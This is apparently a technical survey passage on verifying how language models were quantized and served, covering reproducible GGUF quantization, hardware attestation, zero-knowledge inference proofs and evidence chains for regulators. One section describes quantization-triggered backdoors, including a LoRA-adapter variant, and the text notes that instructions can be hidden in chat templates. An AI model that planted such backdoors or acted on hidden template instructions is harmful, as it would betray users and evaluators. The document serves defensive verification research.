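With only the information on the model card, one of the eight files matched. Six more matched on x86 once Liu and Tsai had the recipe, meaning the format used for each tensor, which they copied from the file's header. The cards for those six named a standard preset, but the publisher had stored many of the tensors in more precise formats than the preset uses. For one model, Liu and Tsai repeated all 23 of the compressed versions that the publisher offers, and each matched only with the recipe.

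On Arm, five of the eight files matched with both the recipe and the compiler setting. Two of the three failures were harmless. In each of those two files, one tensor contains blocks of all zeros. The quantizer divides zero by zero to find their codes, and the two types of processor turn the result into different codes. The files' hashes therefore differ, but the recovered weights are zero either way.

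Liu and Tsai tried six combinations of compiler, processor and setting, but none reproduced the published 4-bit version of Qwen2.5-7B. The publisher had made it with an older version of llama.cpp, which is compiled by default for the processor of the machine that builds it. With another model from the same period, four honest attempts produced three different results, none of which matched the published file. A mismatch is therefore evidence of cheating only if the verifier knows the build environment.

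The results cover only the weights of files from one publisher. Liu and Tsai left out the descriptive data because llama.cpp writes the importance matrix's local file path into it. An attacker can hide instructions in a chat template without changing any weights, so a verifier has to check the template separately. The comparison also started from the publisher's own 16-bit copy of each model, but the developer's signature covers the earlier file that copy was converted from. For one model, Liu and Tsai repeated that conversion too, and the result matched exactly.

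### Why honest results differ

Most of the differences between processors come from an operation called *fused multiply-add*. To compute a × b + c, a processor can multiply, round the product, add c and round again. Many processors can also multiply and add in one step, rounding only at the end. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and computes 1.23 × 1.01 − 1.24. The exact product is 1.2423. Rounding it to 1.24 before subtracting gives 0, while rounding only at the end gives 0.0023.

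A quantizer compares many candidate scales, and when two are almost equally good, a tiny difference of this kind can change which one it picks, which then changes some of the codes. When Liu and Tsai compressed the same model with the default Arm and x86 builds of a recent version, three of the four formats they tried gave different files. The fourth, an 8-bit format, involves no search for a scale and gave identical files. Repeating the job with the same program on the same machine always gave the same result.

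Compiling llama.cpp with a setting that forbids the fused operation made all four formats match on both processors. For the one model tested, perplexity was 10.750 with the setting and 10.744 without it, a difference small enough to be chance. The setting is not the default, and another developer's proposal to make it so was still open in September 2026. Even with the setting, a publisher has to record the version of llama.cpp, because a new version may work differently.

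### Calibration statistics

In all these tests, Liu and Tsai used the publisher's importance matrix. They also tried to recompute it from the calibration text that the publisher links to. They had the right text and used the stated version of llama.cpp. The token counts matched for all 186 entries in the file, but the importance values did not match for any of them. The typical difference was only about 0.005%, yet it changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors when they repeated the quantization.

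So a publisher has to release the importance matrix itself, because releasing the calibration text is not enough. A firm that calibrates a public model with confidential documents could publish the matrix and keep the documents private. The matrix is a statistical summary of how the model responded to the text, so it should reveal much less than the text, although Liu and Tsai did not study how much it reveals.

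Re-deriving the quantized model can't show that the importance matrix is fair. A dishonest quantizer could pick calibration text that makes the model worse at a particular task, publish the resulting matrix and still pass the check.

### Approximate matches and partial checks

A verifier who can't reproduce the build environment might accept a file that is close enough. Liu and Tsai estimate that a cheat could then alter up to about 0.2% of the weights without exceeding honest variation, or about two million weights of 1.5 billion. They also made a targeted edit that escaped their statistical test and changed the model's completion of "the opposite of hot is" to "hot".

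Checking a random part of the file doesn't work well either. A model with 7 billion weights has about 27 million *superblocks*, groups of 256 weights. If a cheat has altered 100 of them, a verifier needs to check about 800,000 for a 95% chance of finding an altered one. The verifier also needs the matching parts of the original model. Authenticating those parts with an ordinary hash of the whole original requires downloading all of it, and a verifier who has done that would do better to repeat the whole quantization.

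Liu and Tsai propose that whoever quantizes a model should sign a list of all the inputs. Volunteers could then repeat the job and publish their results in a transparency log, so ordinary users would only have to look them up. If the build settings guarantee a single correct result, one honest volunteer is enough to expose a false file. The tool ggufpacker already records the inputs and repeats the quantization on several machines for files created with it.

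### When the original is secret

Repeating a quantization requires the original weights, so outsiders can't check a quantized version of a secret model this way. The provider could let an auditor do it, but the auditor would then see the weights.

Trusted hardware can do the quantization instead. In the system that Schnabl and colleagues built for testing secret models, an enclave can also quantize the provider's model, hash both versions and publish an attestation that links the two hashes. The enclave returns the quantized model to the provider in encrypted form. Schnabl and colleagues added this step so that an auditor could test the quantized model in an enclave too small for the full one, while the provider serves the full model to customers.

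The paper describes a test of the compressed model as a valid approximation of a test of the full one, but the attestation shows only that one model came from the other. In the paper's tests, the 4-bit model scored 7.5 points lower on MMLU than the 16-bit one, although the two also ran with different context sizes. If a regulator sets a minimum score or a maximum rate of harmful answers, one version could pass and the other fail.

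PAL\*M covers quantization with its general weight-optimization statement, and Chantasantitam and colleagues tested it on Llama-3.1-8B. Quantizing the model took 813 seconds with PAL\*M's measurements and 774 without them. That is an increase of 5.1%, which the paper reports as 4.8% because it divides the extra time by the total. Hashing accounted for 28 of the 39 extra seconds and the signed reports for about one. Chantasantitam and colleagues think delays in moving data to the GPU probably explain gaps like the remaining 10 seconds or so.

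Attestation is especially useful for methods that run on GPUs, such as GPTQ and AWQ (the method used in the PAL\*M test). Liu and Tsai did not test these methods, but they suspect that repeated runs may not match exactly and that verifiers may have to rely on attestation.

AWQ normally uses calibration data, but Chantasantitam and colleagues state that this job used no dataset. AutoAWQ, the software they used, can load a standard sample of public text when the user doesn't supply any, and it probably did so here.

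If so, the evidence would contain no separate hash of the calibration text. This is harmless if the text was part of the approved disk image, because the image's hash would cover it. But if the program read the text from the unprotected disk or downloaded it during the job, the server's owner could have substituted other text. The regulator would see no sign of this, because the hashes of the original model and the settings would still be correct. PAL\*M could easily fix this by treating the calibration text as the optional dataset in its statement.

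### Rounding as something to prove

A zero-knowledge proof of quantization would need no trusted hardware, and part of it looks simple. Rounding to the nearest step never moves a number by more than half a step. For a weight w, a scale s and a code q, an honest quantizer therefore satisfies

|w − s × q| ≤ s/2.

In the example above, the weight is 0.37 and the scale is 0.1, so the limit is 0.05. The honest code, 4, gives an error of 0.03 and passes. The neighbouring codes, 3 and 5, give errors of 0.07 and 0.13 and fail. Once the scale is fixed, a cheat can't choose a different code unless the weight is exactly halfway between two steps.

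Proof systems work with whole numbers, so the provider could express the values in hundredths and double both sides to remove the fraction:

−10 ≤ 2 × (37 − 10 × 4) ≤ 10

The expression in the middle equals −6, so the code passes. The provider would commit to all the weights, scales and codes, then prove the inequality for each weight without revealing any of them. A model with 8 billion weights would need 8 billion checks, but the provider would do them only once, whereas a proof of fine-tuning needs new calculations for every training step.

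The inequality is not enough by itself, because a dishonest provider could choose a bad scale. With a scale of 1, the quantizer would store every weight between −0.5 and 0.5 as zero. Each error would be within the limit of 0.5, but the model would be useless. The proof therefore also has to cover the choice of scale. This is fairly easy if the scale follows a simple formula, such as the largest weight in the block divided by 7. For a search like llama.cpp's, the provider would have to prove that no other candidate scale gave a smaller error, which could take many times as much work.

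Some honestly computed codes also break the rule. If the scale is 0.05, the largest code, 7, stands for 0.35, so a weight of 0.68 has an error of 0.33. GPTQ causes a different problem because it adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for earlier rounding errors. A proof for GPTQ would have to cover those adjustments too.

No published system seems to prove that a model was quantized correctly, but existing systems contain some of the necessary parts. *Certified but Private* (2026) describes a zero-knowledge proof that small changes to an input can't change a neural network's answer. For each neuron, the prover shows that hidden numbers satisfy certain inequalities, and the rounding rule needs the same kind of check.

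Other systems quantize a model to prepare for a different proof, that of the provider's answers. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) examines ways of converting a model to whole-number arithmetic for this purpose. The paper lists closeness to the original model as a desirable property of the conversion, but the relation the provider proves contains only the converted model.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) avoids the conversion and has the provider commit to the weights exactly as it runs them, including their number format. A customer can then check an answer against that commitment, but the check doesn't show where the weights came from. A proof of the rounding step could show this by linking the commitment to an earlier one for the original model.

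The commitments in such a proof would have to include secret random values. *zkLLMPoT* points out that each row of quantized weights has a small range of values, so without this randomness an auditor could guess a row, recompute its commitment and confirm the guess.

### Models that misbehave only after quantization

Rounding also lets an attacker change a model's weights without changing its quantized version. With a scale of 0.1, for example, the quantizer stores every weight between 0.35 and 0.45 as 4. In one kind of attack, the attacker trains a model to misbehave and works out the range in which each weight rounds to the same value. The attacker then trains the full-precision model to behave well again while keeping every weight within its range. The published model passes its tests, but anyone who quantizes it gets the harmful version. If a format uses a complicated search to choose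 the scale, the attacker can't calculate the ranges exactly, but estimates can be good enough.

*Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) considers an attacker who publishes a model on a site such as Hugging Face and has no influence over what users do with it. The attack depends on users testing the model at full precision and then quantizing it on their own machines. The harmful behaviour also has to look like an ordinary weakness of a small model. An outside attacker doesn't know which quantization method a user will choose, so they can only target the common defaults, but an insider may know the method in advance.

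Attackers may not need to publish a whole model. According to *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026), earlier attacks of this kind worked against GPTQ, AWQ and GGUF, but the attacker had to control either the full base model or the quantization software. In the paper's new attack, the attacker supplies only a LoRA adapter and doesn't know how the victim will quantize the model. A company could therefore check the base model and the quantization software carefully and still be vulnerable.

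These attacks may take some skill. Liu and Tsai ran the published code for one of them on a model with half a billion weights, and the attack didn't work. They describe this as a preliminary attempt.

None of the checks in this section would detect such an attack, because the quantization itself is done correctly. Re-derivation would reproduce the harmful file exactly, an enclave would sign a true statement about it, and every rounding error would be within the limit. The checks would detect a different attack, in which someone tampers with the quantization software to make it round selected weights in the wrong direction. The resulting file wouldn't match a correctly quantized one, and the altered codes would break the rounding rule.

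The most direct precaution is to test the compressed model instead of relying on tests of the original. PAL\*M's evaluation statement could tie the test score to the compressed file's hash, although a test may still miss behaviour that only a rare phrase triggers. Researchers have also developed defences that round some weights differently to disrupt a hidden attack. As Liu and Tsai point out, the result then no longer matches the standard quantization, so the publisher would have to include the defence in the recipe for anyone else to reproduce the file.

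## Can a whole chat session be proved?

Once a fine-tuned or quantized model is in service, most people see only its answers. Suppose a doctor asks a hospital's chatbot three questions about a patient. A regulator may later want to know which model produced the third answer and what text it had been given by then.

### One answer and a session

Chantasantitam and colleagues define one property statement for a single answer and another for an answer within a chat. In the table, q is the latest prompt, r is the answer, and H is the session history, which ends with q and r.

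| | Single answer | Answer in a session |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | q, model, tokenizer | q, model, tokenizer |
| Outputs | r | r and H |
| Property | r = model(tokenizer(q)) | r = model(tokenizer(H without its last pair, followed by q)) |
| Evidence | Hashes of q, r, the model and the tokenizer | The same four hashes and a hash of H |

Both kinds of evidence also include the GPU's signed report.

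Say the doctor first mentions that the patient takes warfarin, a blood thinner, and asks whether she can have ibuprofen. The doctor then asks about paracetamol, and finally requests a short note to give to the patient. The model reads more text each time:

| Turn | What the model reads | What the history hash covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | q₁ | (q₁, r₁) |
| 2 | q₁, r₁, q₂ | (q₁, r₁), (q₂, r₂) |
| 3 | q₁, r₁, q₂, r₂, q₃ | (q₁, r₁), (q₂, r₂), (q₃, r₃) |

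The regulator receives the transcript and the quote for the third turn, hashes the transcript and compares the result with the quote. If the hospital has deleted the first turn to hide the mention of warfarin, the regulator hashes two pairs instead of three and gets a value that doesn't match the quote. Changing a single word of r₂ has the same effect.

The third quote proves what the model read, but not that the model wrote the earlier answers. A chat can last for days, so the server may keep the history on its unprotected disk between turns. A dishonest host could alter r₂ there, and the third quote would be valid for the altered history. To catch this, the regulator also needs the earlier quotes. It removes the last pair from the transcript, hashes the rest and compares the result with the history hash in the second quote. If r₂ was altered, the two hashes won't match.

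That check requires the full text of the chat. A regulator who receives only hashes can't tell whether the third history continues the second, because PAL\*M hashes the whole list afresh each time. Chaining the hashes would solve this:

c₃ = hash(c₂ ‖ hash(q₃) ‖ hash(r₃))

The third quote already contains the hashes of q₃ and r₃, so the regulator could compute c₃ from c₂ without reading either message. For a private chat, commitments should replace the plain hashes, because short prompts are easy to guess.

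### Why a single prompt costs so much

Chantasantitam and colleagues timed a single question and a session of 50 questions about ten short stories. The last column gives the share of the total time that PAL\*M added.

| Model | One prompt, without → with PAL\*M | 50 prompts, without → with PAL\*M | Share added, one prompt / 50 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.5 s → 43.3 s | 227 s → 256 s | 66% / 11% |
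| Gemma-3-4B | 22.1 s → 40.6 s | 471 s → 490 s | 46% / 4% |
| Phi-4-Mini | 13.4 s → 29.9 s | 233 s → 249 s | 55% / 7% |

Compared with the run without measurements, a single answer took between 1.8 and 3 times as long, and a session took 4–13% longer.

Almost all of the extra time goes into hashing the model's weights, which the program does once per run. For Llama, hashing took 27.2 seconds with one prompt and 28.3 seconds with 50. A service that keeps the model in protected memory could hash it at startup and spread those 27 seconds over thousands of chats.

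The session figures probably leave out some of the time needed to prove every answer. Producing the signed reports took 0.92 seconds for the whole session and 0.75 seconds for a single prompt, so the program evidently made one quote for all 50 answers. The regulator in the example needed a quote after each answer, which would add about 37 seconds. The Llama session would then take about 29% longer than without PAL\*M.

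### What the model reads besides the chat

The session formula describes a plain exchange of questions and answers, while commercial chatbots involve a good deal more.

A language model gives a probability for every possible next token, and other software picks one, usually at random. A setting called the *temperature* controls how often that software picks unlikely tokens. PAL\*M's definitions list neither the temperature nor the random seed. If these are fixed in the program, the hash of the disk image covers them, but if the program reads them from an unmeasured file, the host can change them undetected. Solberg's statement for Sable, the whole-number proof system described earlier, includes the temperature, the maximum length and the tokens that end an answer. Without a rule for where an answer ends, the first part of any valid answer would also be valid, and a server could cut "Yes,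 unless she has liver disease" down to "Yes".

The system prompt is another gap in the evidence. If the program adds it after hashing q, the model's input includes text that the evidence doesn't cover. If the program includes it in q, the doctor can't recompute the hash without seeing instructions that the business may want to hide. A separate commitment to the system prompt would be better, since a regulator could then check that every user got the same one. The chat template often comes in the same folder as the tokenizer, so the evidence covers it only if the program hashes the file that contains it.

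Long chats cause a more serious problem, because the software may drop the oldest turns or replace them with a summary to fit the model's token limit. PAL\*M's formula treats the model as reading the entire history. If the software had dropped the first turn, the regulator would wrongly conclude from the evidence that the model's input included the mention of warfarin. To avoid this, the program has to hash the exact text that the model reads. If a model wrote the summary, that step needs its own statement.

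Chatbots also search for documents and call other software, for instance to look up a laboratory result. The evidence should include a hash of each text that these searches and calls add to the conversation. Even then, the regulator learns only that the model read a certain result. To show that the result came from the database, the database would have to sign its replies. Some models write out hidden reasoning before they answer, and r doesn't include that reasoning.

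A fuller statement would have two parts:

text = Build(system prompt, template, history, documents, tool results, q)

(reasoning, r) = Generate(model, tokenizer, text, settings, seed)

The disk image's hash would identify the code of Build and Generate, and the evidence would contain a hash or commitment for every item in the formulas. This would require only small changes to PAL\*M, since the program already handles all these items and would just have to measure them.

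### Rerunning the model until the answer suits

As with fine-tuning, a provider can rerun a chat and show only the result it likes. Suppose a hospital wants to show an insurer that its model recommended an expensive scan, but the model does so in only 20% of runs. If the hospital runs the chat ten times, it has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of getting the recommendation at least once. It can then present that answer with a genuine attestation quote.

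Chantasantitam and colleagues propose expiring nonces, which limit the time available but not the number of attempts. In the session test, Llama took about 4.5 seconds per answer, so the hospital could make 13 attempts before a one-minute nonce expired.

Repeating a run under Sable is pointless because the same inputs always give the same answer. Sable derives the random seed from the nonce, the prompt, the settings and the commitment to the weights, and its arithmetic is exact. This works less well on ordinary GPUs. As Solberg points out, floating-point results can change with the number of requests a GPU processes together, and one changed token changes everything after it. A provider could therefore get different answers from the same seed by varying the load.

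The nonce also has to come from the party that needs convincing, or from a public source of random numbers. If the hospital chose the nonce, it could try many until one produced a favorable seed. Someone who controls the prompt can get a new seed by adding a space to the prompt. A server could also refuse to answer until a client's nonce produced a favorable seed. Solberg suggests that clients count refusals, or send a nonce only after the server has committed to answering.

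Session evidence helps when someone asks the same question five times in one chat, because the four unwanted answers are part of the history. Chantasantitam and colleagues therefore suggest that verifiers might accept only this kind of evidence. But the hospital could start a new chat for each attempt, or go back to the second turn and continue differently. Both branches would have valid quotes, and the hospital could show whichever it preferred. It could also leave out an embarrassing final turn, because the quotes for the earlier turns are valid without it.

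A public transparency log would make this harder. The program could refuse to release an answer until the log had accepted the quote, and the regulator could then search for other quotes with the same nonce or the same earlier history. The hospital could still avoid a match by rewording the prompt in a new chat, so the regulator would also need to know how many chats the hospital had run.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of answers

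The first zero-knowledge systems for language models were slow. In 2024, zkLLM took up to 15 minutes to prove one inference with a model of 13 billion weights. *zkGPT* proved an inference with GPT-2, about a hundredth the size, in about 22 seconds on an ordinary processor. Both systems hide the weights. *NanoZK* (2026) splits the proof by layer and keeps each part below four kilobytes, but it projects that proving an inference with a model the size of GPT-2 would take about two minutes, even with 12 GPUs.

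*Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, which Anthropic released in November 2026. With FlashProve, a provider commits to a model and then proves that a response came from it. The tests used Llama 4 Maverick, which has 401 billion weights and uses about 16 billion of them for each token. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times ordinary inference. That is far below the "thousands of times" that Jin and colleagues gave for earlier systems in March.

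FlashProve hides the weights, so it suits a proprietary model. According to Solberg's comparison of FlashProve with Sable, FlashProve works on windows of 1,024 tokens, and one H100 proves a batch of 24 windows at about 111 tokens per second, or nearly four minutes per batch. By default, each proof checks only one token, the most likely one to follow the window. An optional mode checks every token of a stored reply against a looser standard. FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, and it accepts a reply that the server has cut short.

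These limits matter less if the customer only wants to know which model is running. Suppose a cheaper model would choose a different token 10% of the time. Checking 20 random tokens would have an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of exposing the substitution. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report on a workshop held by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes this kind of proof as feasible with current methods and commercially useful, because it could link the deployed model to the one that outsiders evaluated.

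The provider also has to serve the version of the model it proves. FlashProve's whole-number version chose a different token from the 16-bit model at 6.8% of positions on one set of texts and 9.4% on another. If these differences were independent, the two versions would produce the same 50-token answer only about 3% of the time, even at the lower rate.

Sable proves more of a chat, since a single proof covers every token of a reply, the random sampling and the rule for when the reply ends. The 92.5-second proof mentioned earlier, over 4,096 tokens, costs about 6.4 cents, and one over 16,384 tokens takes 398 seconds. For the three models tested, the proofs are 106 to 477 mebibytes, and checking one takes 19 to 56 seconds on a single processor core.

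However, Sable is unsuitable for a secret model because each proof reveals a little of the encoded weights. Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would be enough to reconstruct all of them. The customer must also see the complete text that the model read, including any system prompt.

Proving a chat turn by turn repeats a lot of work because each proof covers the whole conversation so far. If each of ten turns adds 400 tokens, the proofs grow from 400 tokens to 4,000 and cover 22,000 in total, which would take roughly eight minutes at Sable's speed. But a token's probabilities depend only on the text before it, so one pass over the finished transcript gives the probabilities for all ten answers. If the statement being proved allowed several answers, one proof could cover the whole chat in about a minute and a half. Sable's current statement allows only one prompt and one answer, and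 the single pass would fail if the service had shortened the history between turns.

Two other projects aim at commercial services. Song's FlashProve-Next is meant to prove replies with hidden prompts, hidden reasoning and random sampling. In one test, a proof for a model with only 0.6 billion weights took 450 seconds of GPU time. Song hasn't finished showing that this version is zero-knowledge. The start-up Attestable announced a system in August 2026. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, that system is limited to 16,000 tokens for now, and the company calls its measurements alpha results.

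### Checking part of the computation

Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, prove much less but need only milliseconds. While the model runs, each of its small units, called neurons, combines numbers from the layer before it and passes on a result, its *activation*. The provider commits to all the activations with a hash tree. The customer then picks a random number in the model's output, and the provider reveals the activations and weights that produced it. The customer checks that

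activation = φ(weight₁ × input₁ + weight₂ × input₂ + …),

where φ is the activation function. If the inputs are 4 and 1, the weights are 0.5 and 2, and φ leaves positive numbers unchanged, the activation must be 4. The customer next picks one of the inputs at random, checks how the layer before produced it, and continues back to the prompt.

Anchuri and colleagues first considered checking isolated neurons. This failed because the differences between two models appear mostly in the later layers, so the wrong model usually passes a check in an early layer. Following a path back to the prompt worked much better. In tests on an image classifier and Llama-2-7B, this method detected every model that behaved very differently from the right one, and several attempts to forge the activations failed.

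The method gives a much weaker guarantee than a full proof because it is designed to catch only models that behave substantially differently from the claimed one. A good quantized version behaves almost like the original, so it might pass. Each check also reveals some of the weights, so the method can't be used for secret models without an added zero-knowledge layer.

AFTUNE, the sampling system that Jin and colleagues built for fine-tuning, can check answers in the same way, without revealing the weights. If it groups the layers in fours, Llama-3.1-8B has eight groups. If the provider cheats in one group per answer, a customer who checks one group at random has a 12.5% chance of catching it in a single answer and about a 74% chance over ten answers.

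With 16-bit numbers, however, AFTUNE's tolerance for rounding errors is too loose for checking answers. Jin and colleagues found changes to the numbers passing between groups that altered the model's output but were about as small as ordinary rounding errors. It would be difficult for a provider to work out such a change before the user gave up waiting, but it might be possible. With 32-bit numbers, the rounding errors were 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller, and even the smallest successful change could be detected. The customer would therefore have to insist on 32 bits, although many services use 16 or fewer to save money.

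### Testing for a secretly quantized model

A checker who has the weights can rerun the text and look for signs of a different model. In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the provider sends a compact fingerprint of the model's activations with each answer. The checker runs the agreed model on the same text and compares its activations with the fingerprint. In the paper's tests, this method detected every change to the model, the prompt or the numerical precision, with no false alarms. The fingerprints take 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, so a 1,000-token answer needs about eight kilobytes.

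Rerunning the model to check an answer is faster than generating the answer, because the checker already has all the tokens and can process them in parallel. *VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses this to let members of a network check one another's answers, and estimates that checking takes about 1% of the resources needed for inference. That estimate seems optimistic, because it divides the prompt's length by the combined length of the prompt and answer, although the checker has to process the answer too. The saving comes from using the GPU more efficiently, so it should be smaller for a busy service that already generates answers for many users at once. The scheme also assumes that most checkers in the network are honest.

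Random sampling makes quantization harder to detect, because many different answers are plausible. The agreed specification in *DiFR* (2025) therefore includes the random seed as well as the weights, precision and sampling settings. Suppose the original model gives "yes" a probability of 0.60 and a quantized version gives it 0.58. If the software picks "yes" whenever a random number is below that probability, 0.59 produces "yes" with the original model and another word with the quantized version. A checker with the seed can see that the word is wrong. If this happened at 2% of the tokens, a 1,000-token answer would contain about 20 mismatches, which the checker would compare with the number that rounding errors normally cause.

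These tests require the weights, so a customer can't run them on a secret model. The provider could run a test in an enclave that signs the result, but the test would be slow unless the enclave had a protected GPU.

| Method | What it establishes | What the checker needs | Current cost | Suits secret weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAL\*M | The attested program produced the answer from this model and history | Quotes, reference hashes and the transcript | 4–13% more time for 50 prompts | Yes |
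| FlashProve | A token is the committed model's most likely choice | The proof and the commitment | 70–95 times ordinary inference | Yes |
| Sable | The whole reply is exactly right, including sampling | The proof and the full text | 41–50 times ordinary inference | No |
| Lightweight proofs | The model isn't a substantially different one | Some activations and weights | Milliseconds per proof | No |
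| AFTUNE | The sampled layers computed correctly | An enclave at the provider | Recomputing the sampled layers | Yes |
| TOPLOC, VeriLLM, DiFR | The answer is statistically consistent with the agreed model | The weights | One parallel pass over the text | Only inside an enclave |

PAL\*M has by far the lowest overhead of the methods that cover a complete chat with a secret model, but it depends on hardware that a determined owner can defeat. FlashProve doesn't depend on that hardware, but it has much higher overhead and currently proves less about each answer.

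### What confidential chat services attest

Some companies already use attestation in their AI services, mainly to assure users that nobody else can read their messages. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, handles requests too demanding for an iPhone. The phone encrypts a request only for servers whose attested software appears in a public log, and outside researchers can inspect that software. This gives users strong evidence about privacy, but not a signed statement that a particular model wrote a particular answer.

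Google's Private AI Compute also relies on attestation, but noze reports that it checks servers against reference values that Google keeps internally. Users therefore have to trust Google to choose the right values. In June 2025, Anthropic and the security firm Pattern Labs published a design for confidential inference that uses protected virtual machines to keep data private while a model processes it.

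Such a service could tie each answer to a published hash of the model's weights, much as Schnabl and colleagues' audit system does. This could provide evidence of which model produced the answer, with little overhead. The provider would have to publish a new hash whenever it updated the model, and would find it harder to quietly switch users to a cheaper one.

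## What may a customer or a regulator conclude from a valid proof?

A regulator who assesses the hospital's chatbot needs more than one proof, because each property statement covers a single operation and the provider changed the model several times before it answered any doctor. Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest joining statements into chains, in which the output of one operation is an input of the next.

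### A chain from base model to answer

Suppose a testing laboratory has approved the provider's secret base model and recorded its hash, shortened here to 3f9a. The provider fine-tunes the model on the hospital's records, quantizes it, runs a safety test and puts it into service.

| Operation | Hashes of the main inputs | Hash of the output |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Base model 3f9a, hospital dataset 71c2 | Fine-tuned model b07c |
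| Quantization | Fine-tuned model b07c, calibration data 5d10 | Quantized model e51d |
| Safety evaluation | Quantized model e51d, test set 90aa | Score 4c36 |
| Chat | Quantized model e51d, prompt 18be | Answer a2f7 |

The regulator starts with the chat answer and works backwards. The hash in the chat evidence, e51d, matches both the model that took the safety test and the quantizer's output. The quantizer's input, b07c, came from the approved base model and the hospital's dataset. The tokenizer's hash must be the same at every step, and every quote must pass the usual checks on its signature, software and GPU.

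If everything matches and nobody has broken the hardware, the regulator may conclude that the named programs made this model from the approved base and the hospital's dataset, that the model got this score on this test, and that it produced this answer.

The provider doesn't need a new quote for every answer. One option in Duddu's slides is for the protected program to create a signing key, attest to it once, and then sign each answer with it. The slides list overheads of 39% to 3,955% for attesting answers individually, and 0.17% to 1.17% with methods like this. If the provider uses a signing key, the regulator has to check that the program keeps the key secret and can't load a different model while using it.

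### Where the chain breaks

If the provider ran the safety test before quantization, the evaluation evidence would contain b07c and the chat evidence e51d. Both quotes would be genuine, but the score would belong to a model that no doctor uses. This matters because quantization can lower a model's scores, and an attacker can prepare a model that misbehaves only once someone quantizes it. The provider should repeat the test on the quantized model, which should take only minutes for a test such as MMLU.

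An adapter that the provider adds after the test is harder to notice. Merging it into the weights changes the model's hash and visibly breaks the chain, but hosts often keep one base model in memory and load a separate adapter for each customer. PAL\*M's statements for answers and chats have entries for the model and the tokenizer but not for an adapter. A program that hashed only the main file would still report e51d, and the chain would look complete even though the doctors were using a model that nobody had tested. As with optional datasets, the statement needs an explicit entry for the adapter, even if it is "none", and the program must refuse to load unmeasured files.

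Harmless changes to a model's file can also break the chain. Splitting the file in two or converting it to another format changes its hash, even if every weight stays the same. The chain needs a statement for each such step, because without one the regulator can't tell a harmless conversion from a swapped model.

### Lawful data and good tests

The hash 71c2 shows which records the provider used, but not whether the patients consented or someone had tampered with the records beforehand. If the provider runs the operation as claimed, the proof is valid even when the records are bad.

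The test score has a similar limit. A model that complies with 3% of dangerous requests still has a 4.8% chance (0.97¹⁰⁰) of refusing all 100 in a test. A hospital whose chatbot used that model and received 10,000 such requests could expect about 300 harmful answers. The test might also be easy, cover the wrong dangers, or contain questions from the training data. An attestation establishes only that the provider ran the test correctly, so someone still has to judge whether the test is adequate.

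### Runs that nobody reports

Selective reporting is a problem for safety tests as well as for single fine-tuning runs and chats. If a provider tested 20 versions of a model on 100 dangerous requests, and each version had a 3% chance of complying with each request, the chance that at least one version refused all 100 would be more than 60%.

It would help if the regulator issued a numbered challenge for each test and demanded a result for every number, including the failures. But a provider that has the questions can still run the test privately before it asks for a number. Schnabl and colleagues' audit system makes this harder because the auditor encrypts the questions so that only an enclave can read them. If every attempt requires a new enclave, the auditor has to encrypt the questions again each time and can count the attempts.

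Claims that something never happened are even harder to prove. A proof of fine-tuning shows that at least one run had certain inputs and outputs. "We never trained a model on these records" is a claim about every run on every computer the provider could use. Valid proofs of other runs don't support that claim, however many there are, because the provider could have trained on the records in a run it didn't prove.

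To support such a claim, the provider would have to account for all its computing. Suppose it has 1,000 GPUs, or 720,000 GPU-hours over 30 days, and can show how it used 99% of that time. The remaining 7,200 hours are enough for about 1,600 jobs like the 4.5-hour fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B in the PAL\*M tests. The regulator would also need a complete list of the provider's chips, including rented ones, and a way to confirm that chips reported as idle were unused. PAL\*M's evidence isn't designed for this, since its measurements don't include how long a job took. The network recorders that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose for large training runs could supply part of this record, but only for machines that the regulator knows about.

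A negative claim about a single model, such as that it was never trained on a certain record, is easier to verify. If a chain covers all of the model's training, starting from random weights, the regulator can check that none of the datasets contained the record. The hospital's chain can't support this claim because it starts with a base model whose training data are unknown and might have included the record.

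### Who vouches for the reference values

Matching hashes prove little unless someone outside the chain can say what each hash stands for. The hospital's chain relies on the ethics board, the chip makers, whoever reviewed the disk image, the laboratory that approved the base model, and whoever chooses the safety test and records its hash.

Duddu puts these parties into two groups: hardware manufacturers, and "trusted certifiers" who vouch for facts that no program can compute. The slides give CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, as an example of a certifier. With this approach, nobody has to inspect each new model by hand, but people still have to read the measuring program, examine the dataset and judge the test. The slides' claim that companies can demonstrate compliance "without manual inspection by agencies" is therefore only partly right. The approach saves work because one review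 of a program can serve every provider that runs it.

If the base model is secret, the laboratory can't hash the weights itself because it isn't allowed to see them. It has to take the hash 3f9a from an attested evaluation, so its approval depends on the same hardware as the rest of the chain. It also can't check the hash against an official list of approved models, because the EU's AI Act has no licensing step for general-purpose models that would produce one.

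A provider shouldn't be the only source of reference values for its own work. If it wrote the measuring program, chose the test and certified the data, a valid chain would show little more than that the provider had been consistent.

### What the current standards bind

Several standards let publishers sign information about a model. In *model signing*, which Sigstore and NVIDIA's NGC catalogue support, the signature ties the publisher's identity to the hashes of the released files. CycloneDX, a format for a software bill of materials (a list of a product's parts), has a machine-learning version that lists a model's components. Neither establishes how the files were made. Liu and Tsai found that none of the specifications they examined requires a quantizer to bind the calibration input to the resulting file.

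*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) is a more ambitious proposal, submitted as a draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. It defines signed records for the training data, the weights, quantization, deployment and each answer. Each record refers to an earlier one by its hash, and the deployment record also identifies the key that will sign the answers.

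The draft would not cover the hospital's chain. It has no record for evaluations or adapters, and its record for a model's weights refers to training data but not to a base model. It has a record for quantization, but its instructions for checking a full chain omit that record. The weight hash doesn't cover the tokenizer or the chat template.

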